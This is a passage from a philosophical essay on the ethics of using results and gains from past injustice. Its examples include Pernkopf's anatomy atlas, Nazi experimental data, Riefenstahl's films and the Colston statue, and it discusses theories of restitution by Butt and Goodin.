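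The researchers then proposed four conditions: that users learn the history, that bioethicists agree that the atlas helps patients, that a rabbinical court also agree, and that the victims have an official memorial. Under these conditions, 93 per cent of the respondents who had been undecided and 59 per cent of those who had been uncomfortable said they would use the atlas. Six per cent of all respondents would not use it under any conditions. Of the 20 respondents of Jewish descent, 40 per cent were comfortable at first, and 75 per cent would use it under the four conditions.

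Surgeons interested in the atlas may have been more likely to reply, and people who have just read a list of ethical safeguards may feel that they are supposed to approve. Still, the safeguards do not change the drawings, so if they really changed people's minds, much of the unease must have been about how surgeons treat the victims when they use the atlas.

The same respondents preferred Pernkopf's plates to those in a standard atlas in all six comparisons, and 79 to 91 per cent found them more detailed. But the researchers showed the plates only to people who were willing to use Pernkopf's atlas. Better photographs and scans may eventually make his atlas unnecessary, and a surgeon with an equally good alternative would be more like the man with the soap.

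### The Vienna Protocol

Rabbi Joseph Polak, who survived the camps as a small child, considered the atlas in a ruling on Jewish law known as the Vienna Protocol. The protocol mainly concerns how to treat discovered remains of Jewish victims, and it recommends burying them. Jewish law generally forbids benefiting from a corpse, though it is less strict about pictures than about tissue. The duty to save a life also overrides almost every other rule. Polak concluded that surgeons may use the drawings to save lives if they tell everyone exactly what the drawings are. He thought this would give the dead some of the dignity they are owed.

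Mackinnon's patient would probably have survived without the operation, though she might have lost her leg, so even this rule needs interpreting. It would also be odd to let a surgeon use the atlas in an emergency but forbid her to study it the evening before an operation.

### Who should decide

The American Medical Association has a more general rule. According to *AMA Code Says* (2021), doctors who cite data from unethical experiments should:

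- disclose that the studies fall short of present standards;
- describe and acknowledge what was unethical about them;
- give a compelling reason for using them, such as saving lives when there are no other relevant data;
- pay respect to the victims.

The third condition would have helped in 1988, when the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying phosgene, a poisonous gas that factories use to make plastics and pesticides. Its consultants had drawn on wartime experiments in which a Nazi doctor gassed prisoners. After 22 of the agency's scientists wrote to object, its head, Lee Thomas, banned the data within three days. Cohen calls this a knee-jerk reaction that was unfair to people living near the factories. If the data would have led to safer limits, the ban left those people less protected. But Thomas also said that the agency could learn much the same from animal experiments and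 from workers exposed by accident, which, if true, was a good reason to refuse.

Some bioethicists would rather not leave such decisions to individuals and have proposed an institute under UNESCO. Experts and representatives of the victims would approve each use, and only for research expected to improve health enough. The institute could stop a cosmetics company from using the data. It would have to approve some uses in advance, because it could not realistically meet while a surgeon was searching for a nerve.

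None of these rules can deal with results that doctors no longer recognise as Nazi results. In 2023, a commission on medicine under the Nazis, set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, rejected the idea that the crimes were the work of a few incompetent fanatics and urged medical schools to teach this history to all their students. DW's *Nazi human experiments still influence medicine today* (2025) quotes Herwig Czech, a historian who helped start the commission, as saying that the experiments now have almost no scientific value. Sabine Hildebrandt of Harvard agrees that doctors no longer actively use most of the data, but points out that some findings passed into textbooks long ago.

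A boycott is therefore impossible in practice, because nobody can avoid a textbook sentence without knowing where it came from. Hildebrandt thinks that labelling the findings isn't enough and that scholars should also name the victims and describe their lives. A database that German researchers opened in 2025 makes this easier. It has detailed profiles of 16,000 victims of forced medical research and more than 13,000 other entries for people whose fates are still uncertain.

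### Riefenstahl's films

Cohen describes a ruling by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein that suggests a way to extend the argument from medicine to culture. Feinstein held that Jews may not use a Torah scroll written by a heretic, but may listen to a heretic's songs and use machines and medicines invented by wicked people. A scroll is used in worship, and a medicine is not. Similarly, some films and monuments exist to express admiration, while a table of temperatures expresses none.

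Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* (1935) shows the Nazi party's 1934 rally at Nuremberg, and begins with Hitler's aeroplane coming down through the clouds. Critics who dislike its politics often praise its camerawork and editing. Mary Devereaux argues in "Beauty and Evil" (1998) that attending only to these formal qualities misses the point of the film, which is to make Hitler and his movement look beautiful. She thinks this vision of them is part of the work, and that because the vision is evil, the film is flawed as art as well as morally.

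She does not conclude that people should stop watching it. They can learn from it how attractive Nazism could look, which is useful if they hope to resist something similar. A viewer may even feel the attraction, and be disturbed by it, without approving of what he sees. On her account, approval depends on how someone watches, which may differ between a history class and a neo-Nazi meeting showing the same reel.

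Riefenstahl's *Tiefland*, a melodrama set in Spain and filmed mostly during the war, raises a different problem. For some scenes she used Roma and Sinti prisoners from Nazi camps as extras, and the Nazis later murdered many of them at Auschwitz. The story does not glorify Hitler, so Devereaux's criticism doesn't apply. The film is troubling because the extras, like the people in Pernkopf's plates, had no choice about appearing in it. A cinema that showed the film could at least tell the audience who the extras were.

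### Statues of wrongdoers

Public statues are closer to Feinstein's scroll, because their usual purpose is to honour someone. Helen Frowe argues in "The Duty to Remove Statues of Wrongdoers" (2019) that governments have a duty to condemn serious violations of people's rights, and that they fail to do so when they keep a statue of someone who committed them, even if the statue honours him for something else. Suppose a school learns that a teacher has abused his pupils and still names a prize after him for his work with the choir. His victims could reasonably conclude that the school does not think the abuse mattered much, even if the citation mentions only music.

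Until 2020 a statue of Edward Colston stood in the centre of Bristol. Colston gave large sums to the city's schools and almshouses, and the statue's plaque called him virtuous and wise. He had also been a senior official of the Royal African Company, which shipped tens of thousands of enslaved people across the Atlantic. On Frowe's view, his gifts to Bristol could not make the statue acceptable.

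A defender can reply that the city could have condemned him and kept the statue by adding a second plaque. This reply has some force, since the same statue can mean different things in different places, and people who walk past one every day may not be honouring anybody. But Bristol did try to write a new plaque, and the people involved could not agree on the wording. A few lines of text may also do little to counter a pedestal, which is the usual way to present someone as admirable.

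Protesters pulled Colston's statue down in June 2020 and rolled it into the harbour. The city recovered it and put it in a museum, lying on its back and still covered in paint. The display preserves the history, as defenders of statues say they want, and is clearly not a tribute. If that is enough to satisfy Frowe's duty, her argument rules out honouring wrongdoers but not keeping their statues. It also gives no reason to close the almshouses, since a resident can benefit from Colston's money without praising him.

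Frowe's view still has a drawback. Many admired people did serious wrong, so applying it consistently would mean removing many statues that few people now object to. A critic could ask her to make exceptions for people whose achievements were great enough, but that would let an achievement justify silence about a crime, which she thinks governments must not allow.

### What innocent beneficiaries owe

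The old man in the almshouse is innocent, but he may still owe something. Daniel Butt argues in "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007) that such duties come from condemnation itself. Someone who sincerely thinks an injustice should not have happened should be willing to help reverse its effects. That willingness is hard to reconcile with insisting on keeping everything the injustice brought them while its victims go without. Butt does not ask beneficiaries to make themselves worse off than they would have been without the injustice.

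The American philosopher Robert Fullinwider suggested why someone might owe nothing for a benefit he never asked for. Suppose a man's neighbour hires workmen to pave the neighbour's driveway, but an enemy of the neighbour swaps their instructions so that they pave the man's driveway instead. Fullinwider thought the man had no duty to pay. Butt's argument implies that if the man sincerely thinks the trick should not have happened, he should be willing to pay his neighbour something, though no more than the new driveway is worth to him. The duty is even clearer if thieves steal the neighbour's paving stones and lay them in the man's driveway, since he has to give them back even though he is just as innocent.

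Robert Goodin starts from cases like the stolen stones. In "Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing" (2013), he argues that people who hold the gains from a wrong should give them up, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. This is less demanding than full compensation, because nobody has to hand over more than he has gained. It is also easier to apply to old crimes, because the wrongdoers don't have to be found. If nobody can identify the victims' heirs either, the gains can go to a public purpose.

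Suppose the company that now runs the canal makes a profit of 10 million a year, but would make only 8 million if its founders had borrowed to pay their workers. Goodin's principle concerns the extra 2 million. The German government and German companies did something roughly similar in 2000, when they set up a foundation that paid about €4.4 billion to 1.66 million former forced labourers under the Nazis or their heirs. Most of the managers and shareholders who contributed were children during the war or not yet born.

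Some benefits can't be returned. The girl who ate the canal's grain cannot give back her life, and no sensible principle would require her to. Knowledge can't be returned either, since nobody would gain if Mackinnon forgot where the nerve was, but she can tell people whose bodies the artists painted. A publisher that made money from the atlas could give that money up, and Butt and Goodin would both have reason to say it should.

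The same reasoning counts against Eva Herman's hint that Germans who drive on the Autobahns are in no position to condemn the people who built them. A commuter who takes the motorway to work withholds nothing from the regime's victims, and taking a slower road would not help them. A construction firm that still held profits from forced labour would bear more responsibility.

No later use of the results changes how we should judge the original act. Rascher had already wronged his prisoners when he put them in the tank. A surgeon who uses his results carelessly may wrong the prisoners again, but that would be her fault and not a further crime of his, just as she would deserve the credit for using the results well.

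Only a consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results has to disagree. On that view, if a rescue team saved a fisherman in 1990 with the help of Rascher's figures, his survival would count in favour of what Rascher did in 1942. Someone who accepted this might let the fisherman die rather than use the data and improve Rascher's record. It makes more sense to save the fisherman and reject the idea that his rescue counts in Rascher's favour.
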